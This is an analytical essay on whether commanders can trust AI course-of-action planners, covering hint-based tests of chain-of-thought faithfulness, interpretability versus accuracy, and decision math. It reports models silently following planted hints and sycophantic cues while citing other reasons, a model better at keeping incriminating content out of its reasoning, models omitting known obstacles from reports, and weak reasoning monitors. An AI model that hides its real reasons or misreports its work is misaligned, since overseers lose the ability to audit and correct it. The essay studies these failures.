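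COA-GPT's template puts the overview before the orders, so the overview can affect the orders that follow. But the model may already have been biased toward one bridge because the staff listed it first, and the overview might not mention that.

In a 2023 experiment, researchers showed two early chatbots sample questions whose correct answer was always A. The chatbots then tended to favor A on new questions but gave other reasons for their answers. For example, if asked for the capital of Australia, with Sydney as option A, such a model might choose Sydney and cite how famous the city is.

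### Planting a hint to see whether the model mentions it

Druce could grade how well people understood his agents because his team knew what drove the agents' decisions. Nobody has that answer key for a language model, so researchers create one by planting a cause. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
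2. Ask again with a hint toward a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

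In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. Training method predicted a model's rate better than model size did. The higher rates don't prove that models became more honest between the two studies, because the models and scoring methods differed. In related work, Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

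Hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people were among the least acknowledged, at 53.9 percent. These hints matter most for a staff. If an officer types that the commander likes the forest trail, the planner may recommend it and cite the tree cover as the reason. That would break the Army's rule against favoring what the commander seems to want, and the stated reasons would not show it.

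Commanders usually read a model's final answer, not the working that precedes it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its working in 55.4 percent of cases, and nowhere in 11.8 percent. Someone who read just the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of the cases. An army that buys a planner based on a language model should insist on access to the working, even if only a few specialists read it.

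Zaman and Srivastava object that an explanation omitting the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short account of a huge calculation has to leave things out. In their tests on three small models, at least 80 percent of the explanations didn't mention the hint. But by other measures, such as whether the answer changed when they replaced the reasoning with three dots, many of those explanations had helped determine the answer, including over half for some models. Given 16 attempts with the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once, while the other two stayed below 50 percent. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was a formatting mark or a hidden label.

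Leaving out a real reason and inventing a false one are different faults, and the hint test alone can't show which has occurred. The difference matters less to a commander, because an explanation that truthfully describes the tree cover but omits the decisive influence still gives her the wrong idea of when the planner will recommend the trail again.

Developers grew more cautious about models' written reasoning during 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading that reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study published in November, Pachocki (2026) expects models to become harder to monitor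 through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its next models were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. These findings come from tests of general-purpose models, mostly about catching misbehavior, but omitting known obstacles would also be a serious fault in a machine planner.

Using another model as the reviewer isn't a reliable fix. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British government test in which a reviewing model missed 19 percent of violations when it saw only another model's actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or explain the result. Simple checks for errors can instead flag too many solutions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not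 Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions in a fresh session and flagged all 13 that contained a confirmed illogical shortcut, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56.

### Judging the plan instead of the planner

One reply is that a staff officer's stated reasons don't record what happened in the officer's brain either, so a commander can judge a machine's plan on its stated merits, just like an officer's. This works for claims that the staff can verify. Suppose a planner writes that the battalion will leave at 5:00, follow the trail unseen and reach the bridge by 9:00 with enough ammunition for the assault. An officer can check on the map whether a ridge overlooks the trail. If the trail is 14 kilometers long and the battalion covers 2.5 kilometers an hour, the march takes 5.6 hours, so the battalion will arrive at about 10:36. A supply officer can compare the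 ammunition with the expected use. These checks reveal a serious error in a few minutes and require no knowledge of the network.

A map and a list of units were enough to refute both of the assistant's notable fabrications in the I/ITSEC trial. It placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where the map showed water, and it confirmed that more armed units were available when there was only one. Price and colleagues recommend that software automatically check such statements against the rules, doctrine and unit positions.

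Claims about the enemy are harder to check. "The defenders will keep their reserve at the crossroads" may be the most important sentence in the plan, but a map can't confirm it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. If a staff runs the plan through a simulator, the result may therefore be no better founded than the claim they are trying to check.

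### Options and assumptions that never appear in the text

Checking what the planner wrote can't uncover an option it left out. COA-GPT's average score rose after the researchers told it to attack the enemy's aircraft and artillery directly. In the illustrated example, its first plan had not sent the aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. An officer could have verified every line of that plan's overview and still missed the better option, which someone had to think of independently. The overview might even have made the officer less likely to think of it, since one-sided explanations can persuade people to accept bad advice.

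Unstated assumptions cause similar problems. In one of its action plans, the I/ITSEC assistant advised the user to "deploy the nearest guard," although the site had only one guard and the assistant had no information about where any unit was. If a human officer had said "nearest," the commander could reasonably have assumed that the officer had looked at the map. Probasco and colleagues worry that conversation in ordinary language encourages people to treat such software like a human companion, which could lead them to make the same assumption about the assistant.

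A planner may also produce a plan when it lacks an essential fact. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on questions that lacked a fact needed to answer them. Most of the models noted early in their reasoning that something might be missing, yet they rarely declined to answer. A planner that behaved this way might note in its reasoning that the river's depth is not given, then produce a confident crossing plan. Newer models may do better, but a staff can easily test for this by deleting a vital fact from the request and seeing whether the planner points out the gap.

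Officers can test a stated reason in the same way, much as Debrief did with its simulated pilot. A language-model planner takes in sentences, so they can delete one and know what they removed. The same request can produce different plans, so they would need to run each version many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner recommends the trail in 18 of 20 runs and explains that the enemy holds the ridge. When the officers delete the sentence about the ridge, it still recommends the trail in 17 of 20 runs. When they instead delete the sentence about the commander's liking for covered approaches, it recommends the trail in only 6 of 20. The officers would then have good reason to think that the planner was following the commander's preference.

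Price and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to phrasing, so the staff should also reword the request to check whether a change in wording alone has the same effect as deleting a sentence. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and COA-GPT is deliberately designed to make changing models easy. Deleting sentences reveals only the influence of facts in the request. If a ford upstream is missing from both the request and the plan, the staff will find it only by studying the river.

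## Should a commander accept a strong recommendation without reasons?

Suppose a machine planner that has done well in exercises recommends a forest trail. The staff has checked every claim it can and still prefers the road, and nobody can explain the planner's recommendation. The commander must choose a route. Those who would let her follow the planner argue mainly that doctors use treatments they can't explain, and that she could lose to an enemy who accepts such plans. Those who would stop her argue that interpretable models often perform just as well, that she has to answer for the decision, and that an enemy may find a flaw her own side has missed.

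### The argument from medicine

In medicine, a rule that favored explained treatments over unexplained ones would have favored radical mastectomy over aspirin. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, although the reason it works is still uncertain. Evidence that patients improved was enough in both cases. But convincing explanations have sometimes led to harmful treatment. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, on the theory that this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

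Some writers draw the same lesson for AI and argue that hospitals should choose diagnostic software by its tested accuracy. They say that preferring interpretable models that miss more diseases may be a "lethal prejudice." *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret even when a black box is more accurate. This is a practical reason to choose interpretable models, since software that doctors refuse to use helps nobody, but it doesn't show that the doctors are right to refuse.

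In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posed a medical version of this question on Twitter. He described a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90 percent of its patients and a human surgeon who cures 80 percent, and asked whether the patient would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. Hinton also points out that people can't explain many of their own judgments. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* gives his example of reading a written number, which people and neural networks can both do without being able to explain how.

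The patient in Hinton's example knows both cure rates, but a commander seldom has comparable figures. Suppose a machine's plans succeed 70 percent of the time and a staff's plans 60 percent. Researchers would need about 356 comparable battles fought with each kind of plan to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, contrasts armed forces with financial firms, whose trades frequently show whether their software is right. Armies fight rarely, and the results of their decisions take longer to appear and depend on many other things. Exercises help, but they only approximate a real operation.

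A good track record also applies only to the use it came from. A neural network trained on hospital records once rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. This matched the records, because doctors usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept many of them alive. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger. A machine planner could learn the same kind of error from past exercises. If commanders attacked along roads only when they had plenty of artillery, roads would look safe in the data, and the planner might recommend a road attack to a battalion with no artillery.

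*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) calls the comparison with drugs misguided and proposes weighing explainability against performance case by case. The comparison does fit some military software. A program that predicts which trucks will break down can be checked against actual breakdowns every week, so a commander can reasonably accept it on its results. The comparison is much weaker for a plan to cross a particular river at a particular bridge against a particular enemy, because that plan hasn't been tested as a drug is in controlled trials with thousands of patients.

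Hinton's patient also accepts the risk for himself. A commander accepts it mostly for other people, many of whom can't refuse.

### What people say they would choose

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 2,475 people without AI expertise about how much explanations matter to them. In one of the seven studies, participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for AI to be explainable, even if it performed accurately, in each of 20 uses. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organizing pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only recommended one, so people may be just as interested in a planner's reasons when it is called "decision support".

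People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the AI was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines. But when they had to choose between explanation and accuracy under those same conditions, they put accuracy first. These findings are compatible because both matter more when the stakes are high. Nussberger and colleagues warn that these attitudes could lead to more AI systems that make important decisions nobody can easily explain.

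In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two British citizens' juries of 18 people. Each jury spent five days hearing experts and debating four uses of AI. For each use, jurors chose between a system that gave full explanations but was less accurate than a human expert, one that gave partial explanations and was as accurate as the expert, and one that gave no explanations but was more accurate than the expert.

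| Use of AI | Full explanation, below expert | Partial explanation, equal to expert | No explanation, above expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting employees | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions, yet nearly all chose the unexplained system for medicine. One group wrote about the transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." More jurors wanted explanations in the other cases, partly so that people could learn from a decision and find bias in the system.

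High stakes alone can't explain this pattern, since criminal justice has high stakes too. The jurors seem to have valued an explanation more where someone could act on it. A commander can act on one in many ways, such as changing the plan or sending scouts to check an assumption, so her position is closer to a criminal court's than to a transplant patient's. The organizers also told the jurors how accurate each system was, so their votes show what people want when they have that information, which a commander usually lacks.

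### Plans that look like mistakes

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that an army that insists on full explanations will lose the machine's best ideas. Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command. They expect advanced AI to find strategies far beyond human ability, and think that the more creative a strategy is, the less a commander will understand it at first. The software might produce a comforting explanation, but nobody could verify it quickly enough in wartime. A commander who rejects such plans risks losing to an enemy who uses them.

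Hill and Blair's historical example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863. Ulysses Grant proposed to march his army deep into enemy territory and leave its supply lines behind. William Sherman thought this reckless but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. By their account, Sherman trusted Grant because he knew him.

The example doesn't quite fit, because Sherman understood the plan well enough to raise specific objections with its author before following it. A commander with an opaque planner may not know what she is disagreeing with. Both brilliant and bad plans can baffle experienced officers, and a single success doesn't show how often a plan that looks reckless is reckless.

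Go and chess offer some support for the claim that creative plans are hard to understand, but players often worked out the reasons for a move afterward, so the difficulty was partly a lack of time. An army can provide some of that time in peacetime. Hill and Blair also cite a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to question an AI's logic. They treat the delay as a problem, but it is one only if the advice was good enough to follow without questions.

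In place of explanations, Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem. The recommendation goes to the commander if the systems agree, and people investigate if they don't. They compare this to artillery, where a unit fires only when independent calculations of the aim match, and then corrects its aim by watching where the shells land.

Agreement among AI systems is stronger evidence when the systems are more independent. If each of three systems had an independent 20 percent chance of approving a certain bad plan, all three would approve it 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). But if all three had trained in the same faulty simulator, they might approve it together, and the second and third approvals would add almost no evidence. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*,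 call this danger "algorithmic monoculture." They fear that armies relying on similar AI will miss novelty and deception that a more varied group of people would notice.

The artillery comparison is weaker for the second step. An observer can see how far a shell landed from the target, but when two planners disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which of them, if either, is right. Requiring agreement also works against the aim of keeping the machine's most creative plans, because a plan that only one system can find will fail the test. Agreement is better suited to catching ordinary errors than to recognizing an unusually creative plan like Grant's at Vicksburg.

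### Does a commander have to choose?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires sacrificing interpretability. She recommends using models that are interpretable from the start, and she criticizes DARPA's graph of the trade-off because it was not based on data. She reports that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of past arrests.

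She helped to predict failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. However, readable results let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In criminal justice, she points to three readable rules based on age and past crimes that are as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to predict who will be arrested again.

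COMPAS also shows what can go wrong when people can't see inside a model. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing.

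A commander could easily face the same problem. Suppose the planner recommends a trail over a road, and she then learns that engineers have cleared the road of mines. She should run the planner again if its recommendation was based on a mined road, but the recommendation should stand if it was already based on a clear one. She might be able to find out which from a list of the planner's inputs and assumptions, without anyone having to explain the network.

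Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a fully black-box model. But most of her examples are single predictions about a person or a piece of equipment. Planning a series of moves for many units against an enemy who responds is closer to playing Go, and nobody has built a readable program that plays Go as well as KataGo. Even a decision tree that imitated a simulated running robot was too large for people to follow.

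A commander may well have to give up some performance if she wants maneuvers chosen by a model whose reasoning she can follow. She has much less reason to accept opaque estimates of march times, fuel or ammunition, because the inputs are meaningful and a simple formula may be just as accurate. An army could require readable models for these estimates even if it lets a neural network choose the route.

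### Answering for a decision that nobody can explain

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors owe their patients an explanation of a diagnosis and a recommended treatment. It adds that a doctor who follows an opaque system without understanding its reasons erodes patient care, even if the system is powerful. Commanders have a similar duty to the people they send into battle, which may be stronger because a patient can refuse an operation but a soldier can't normally refuse a lawful order.

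Brittain-Hale and Soldaat think relying on AI also damages the ability to command. They argue that officers develop judgment by using it, so an officer who keeps deferring to software will never fully acquire it. They add that designers can build political and ethical choices into software where a commander won't see them, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. They want military academies to teach officers to challenge recommendations, keep written accounts of their reasoning, and practice working without the software.

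Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's evidence on deference calls for caution. They report that people in high-stakes settings accept clearly wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, but the West Point cadets did so far less often. A survey with ten pictures of aircraft also can't test the separate worry about losing skill over a career.

A commander's duty to answer for her decision doesn't by itself settle whether she should accept a recommendation without reasons, because she can give reasons for relying on the planner as well as reasons for the plan, such as the cover along the trail. To explain her reliance, she might tell an inquiry, "It had beaten our own plans in 40 exercises against this kind of enemy. We checked its assumption about the reserve, and we could have turned back until 7:00." The inquiry could examine each of these claims and blame her if she had no grounds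 for them. People rely on weather forecasters and engineers in much the same way.

An approximate explanation may help here. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximation can improve users' working understanding of a black box and help clinicians justify their decisions. But if the commander relied on the planner's record and then tells the inquiry she acted because of the tree cover, she hides her actual reason. Her written account should give that reason, even if it is less impressive.

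### An enemy who looks for the flaw

Unlike the cancer a surgeon treats, an enemy studies its opponent's weaknesses. It may not need to understand the planner to exploit it, as the people who beat KataGo with the ring attack showed. Balis and O'Neill expect sophisticated adversaries to insert false data into the information an AI uses, or to swamp that information with irrelevant data.

Ordinary testing is less reassuring when an enemy can exploit a planner's rare flaws. Suppose a planner fails badly in one situation out of 100. A test with 100 randomly chosen scenarios has a 37 percent chance of missing the flaw. If the enemy discovers it and can create that situation in a quarter of all battles, the planner will fail badly in a quarter of them.

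Readable software would help the army's own engineers find such a flaw first, but it would also help an enemy who stole a copy. Rejecting machine plans doesn't remove the danger, because a staff that always follows doctrine is also predictable, and an enemy can learn its habits from a public manual.

### How likely does an error have to be?

Much of the disagreement is about how likely the planner's simulator is to be wrong about this particular battle. An example with invented numbers shows how that likelihood affects the commander's choice.

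| Chance of success | Machine's plan (trail) | Staff's plan (road) |
|---|---|---|
| If the simulation is valid | 70% | 60% |
| If the simulation is invalid | 30% | 55% |

The machine's plan loses far more when the simulation is invalid, because the planner designed it to work in that simulation. Let q be the chance that the simulation is invalid. The overall chances of success are

machine: 0.70(1 − q) + 0.30q = 0.70 − 0.40q

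staff: 0.60(1 − q) + 0.55q = 0.60 − 0.05q

The trail and the road are equally likely to succeed when 0.10 = 0.35q, or when q is about 0.29. If the commander puts the chance of an invalid simulation at 10 percent, her estimated chance of success is 66 percent for the trail and 59.5 percent for the road. If she puts it at 40 percent, the estimates are 54 percent for the trail and 58 percent for the road.

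The commander only needs to judge whether q is above or below roughly three in ten, which is sometimes easy. For example, if the simulated defenders never reinforce a bridge but the real ones have done so twice this month, q is well above that.

The threshold is the advantage of the machine's plan if the simulation is valid, divided by the sum of that advantage and the plan's disadvantage if it isn't, which is 10 / (10 + 25), or 29 percent. A staff can therefore make the plan more acceptable without understanding the network. If keeping a reserve near the road raises the trail's chance of success when the simulation is invalid from 30 to 45 percent, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Raising its chance when the simulation is valid from 70 to 85 percent would have the same effect.

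This calculation treats all failures as equally bad. Suppose success is worth 1, a failed attack along the road is worth 0, and a failure on the trail is worth −0.5 because the battalion would be cut off. The trail is then worth 0.70 − (0.30 × 0.5) = 0.55, less than the road's 0.60, so the commander should reject the machine's plan even if she fully trusts the simulator.

Explanations, tests and outside reviews are all ways to estimate q. Suppose the commander starts with an estimate of 35 percent. On that estimate alone, she would choose the road and succeed about 58 percent of the time. Before choosing, she has an outside team review the simulation. The team objects to 80 percent of invalid simulations and 20 percent of valid ones. If it doesn't object, the chance that the simulation is invalid drops to 12 percent, and she should take the trail. If it does object, the chance rises to 68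 percent, and she should take the road. Following this rule raises her chance of success to about 62 percent.

An explanation is useful in the same way if it would be less convincing when the simulation is wrong. If the software would write an equally convincing explanation whether the simulation is right or wrong, the commander's estimate should stay at 35 percent, even if the explanation reassures her.

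### What could take the place of an explanation?

In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024), an analyst at the research institute RAND, proposes largely giving up on explanations. He argues that only people who already know how to find the right answer can judge an explanation, and they don't need one. This overlooks tasks in which checking an answer is easier than finding it, such as the large mazes. But he sensibly suggests having soldiers work with prototypes in exercises, so that they learn the software's strengths and weaknesses much as they learn a colleague's.

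He also wants developers to train AI for tasks people do badly. An AI that finds a few bombs no soldier would have noticed can be more useful than one that finds many bombs in plain sight. A staff will find it hard to judge plans it would not have thought of, so an army that takes his advice will need checks besides the staff's own judgment.

A commander could test a recommendation that comes without reasons in an independent war game. A separate team would play the enemy without knowing how the planner's simulated enemy behaves, and run the plan in a simulator built by different people. If the plan still works, that is some evidence that it doesn't depend on a quirk of the first simulator. The two simulators may still share an error, particularly about the enemy's morale or intentions, which neither can measure.

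Developers can also state where the software is competent. They should list the terrain, weather, enemies and force sizes used in the tests, the results for each, and the known failures. Balis and O'Neill add that software can monitor itself and warn the operator when its inputs begin to differ from what it has seen before. They mention "continuing trustworthiness," an idea modeled on the checks that keep aircraft fit to fly. Such a warning would raise the commander's estimate of q at the right moment. The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because the software can treat a fatal position as ordinary, as KataGo did with the rings.

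The staff can also ask the planner for rival plans. Suppose it rates its trail plan at 70 percent and its best road plan, which the officers understand, at 68 percent. The commander may gladly accept a rating two percentage points lower for a plan her companies can adapt when something goes wrong. If the best road plan reaches only 50 percent, she learns that the unexplained part of the trail plan matters a great deal, and the staff knows to investigate it. The comparison shows how much she would give up for an explainable plan in this particular decision, although both ratings come from the same simulator.

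Finally, the commander can begin with a reversible step. For example, one company could start down the trail while the other two wait at the fork until scouts report whether the defenders are reinforcing the bridge. The scouts would then check the plan as the outside team did in the example, but with evidence from the real enemy. If their reports were as reliable as that team's review, they would raise the chance of success by about 3.5 percentage points, so waiting makes sense if the delay lowers that chance by less. Some plans have no such step because they depend on surprise or on everyone moving at once, so they require a lower q from the start.

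### Trust in the people behind the software

The commander has to rely on other people for all these checks, because she can't build the second simulator or audit the developer's tests in an evening. Balis and O'Neill argue that trust in military AI has to cover the decision to use it, its data, its processing, its outputs and the organization around it. They treat overall trust as the product of these five, so no trust in one means no trust overall. They consider the organization the hardest of the five and probably the most important.

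One example comes from the French Army, which introduced machines to pack parachutes. The parachute regiments lost confidence in the packing and regained it when the army required the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute picked at random from those it had packed. The soldiers didn't need an explanation of the machine because they could see that someone who knew it well was willing to risk his life on it, and that he couldn't choose a good parachute for himself.

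The developer of planning software can't offer such a clear demonstration, because one plan's success is weak evidence that the next will succeed. But an army can copy parts of the arrangement by letting outsiders choose the test scenarios and making a named officer responsible for the decision to field the software.

Balis and O'Neill warn that demanding a high level of explainability keeps British forces from using more powerful AI, and they think rigorous testing may sometimes be enough. They also concede that trust without adequate testing would be "blind trust," and that nobody yet has a satisfactory way to test systems that learn. This weakens the case for accepting unexplained recommendations more than they allow, because they would substitute testing for explanation.

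### What policy and the law of war ask of a commander

Official policies have mostly called for understanding in general terms. The US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, state that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods should be auditable. NATO's October 2021 principles include explainability and traceability, and call for AI that is appropriately understandable. The Pentagon's January 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not cover software that only drafts plans.

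The people who apply these texts must largely decide for themselves what "appropriate" means, and none of the texts requires software to give reasons for each recommendation. Governments revise such documents, so a staff should confirm which version is in force before relying on one.

The law of armed conflict is less flexible. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues set out its main principles for the conduct of war in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Soldiers may attack enemy combatants and military targets but may not deliberately attack civilians. They may use only the force they need to gain a military advantage. If they expect an attack to harm civilians, they must weigh that harm against the value of the objective. They may not use inhumane weapons. Australia's military AI must comply with this law, like all its other military systems.

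These principles don't require a commander to know how a network works. She could lawfully send the battalion down an empty forest trail because a planner with a good record recommended it. But suppose the plan also includes shelling a riverside mill where several families are sheltering, and nobody on the staff can say what the shelling would achieve. She may not order the attack until someone can tell her its purpose, because she can't weigh the harm to the families against a military advantage that no one can identify.
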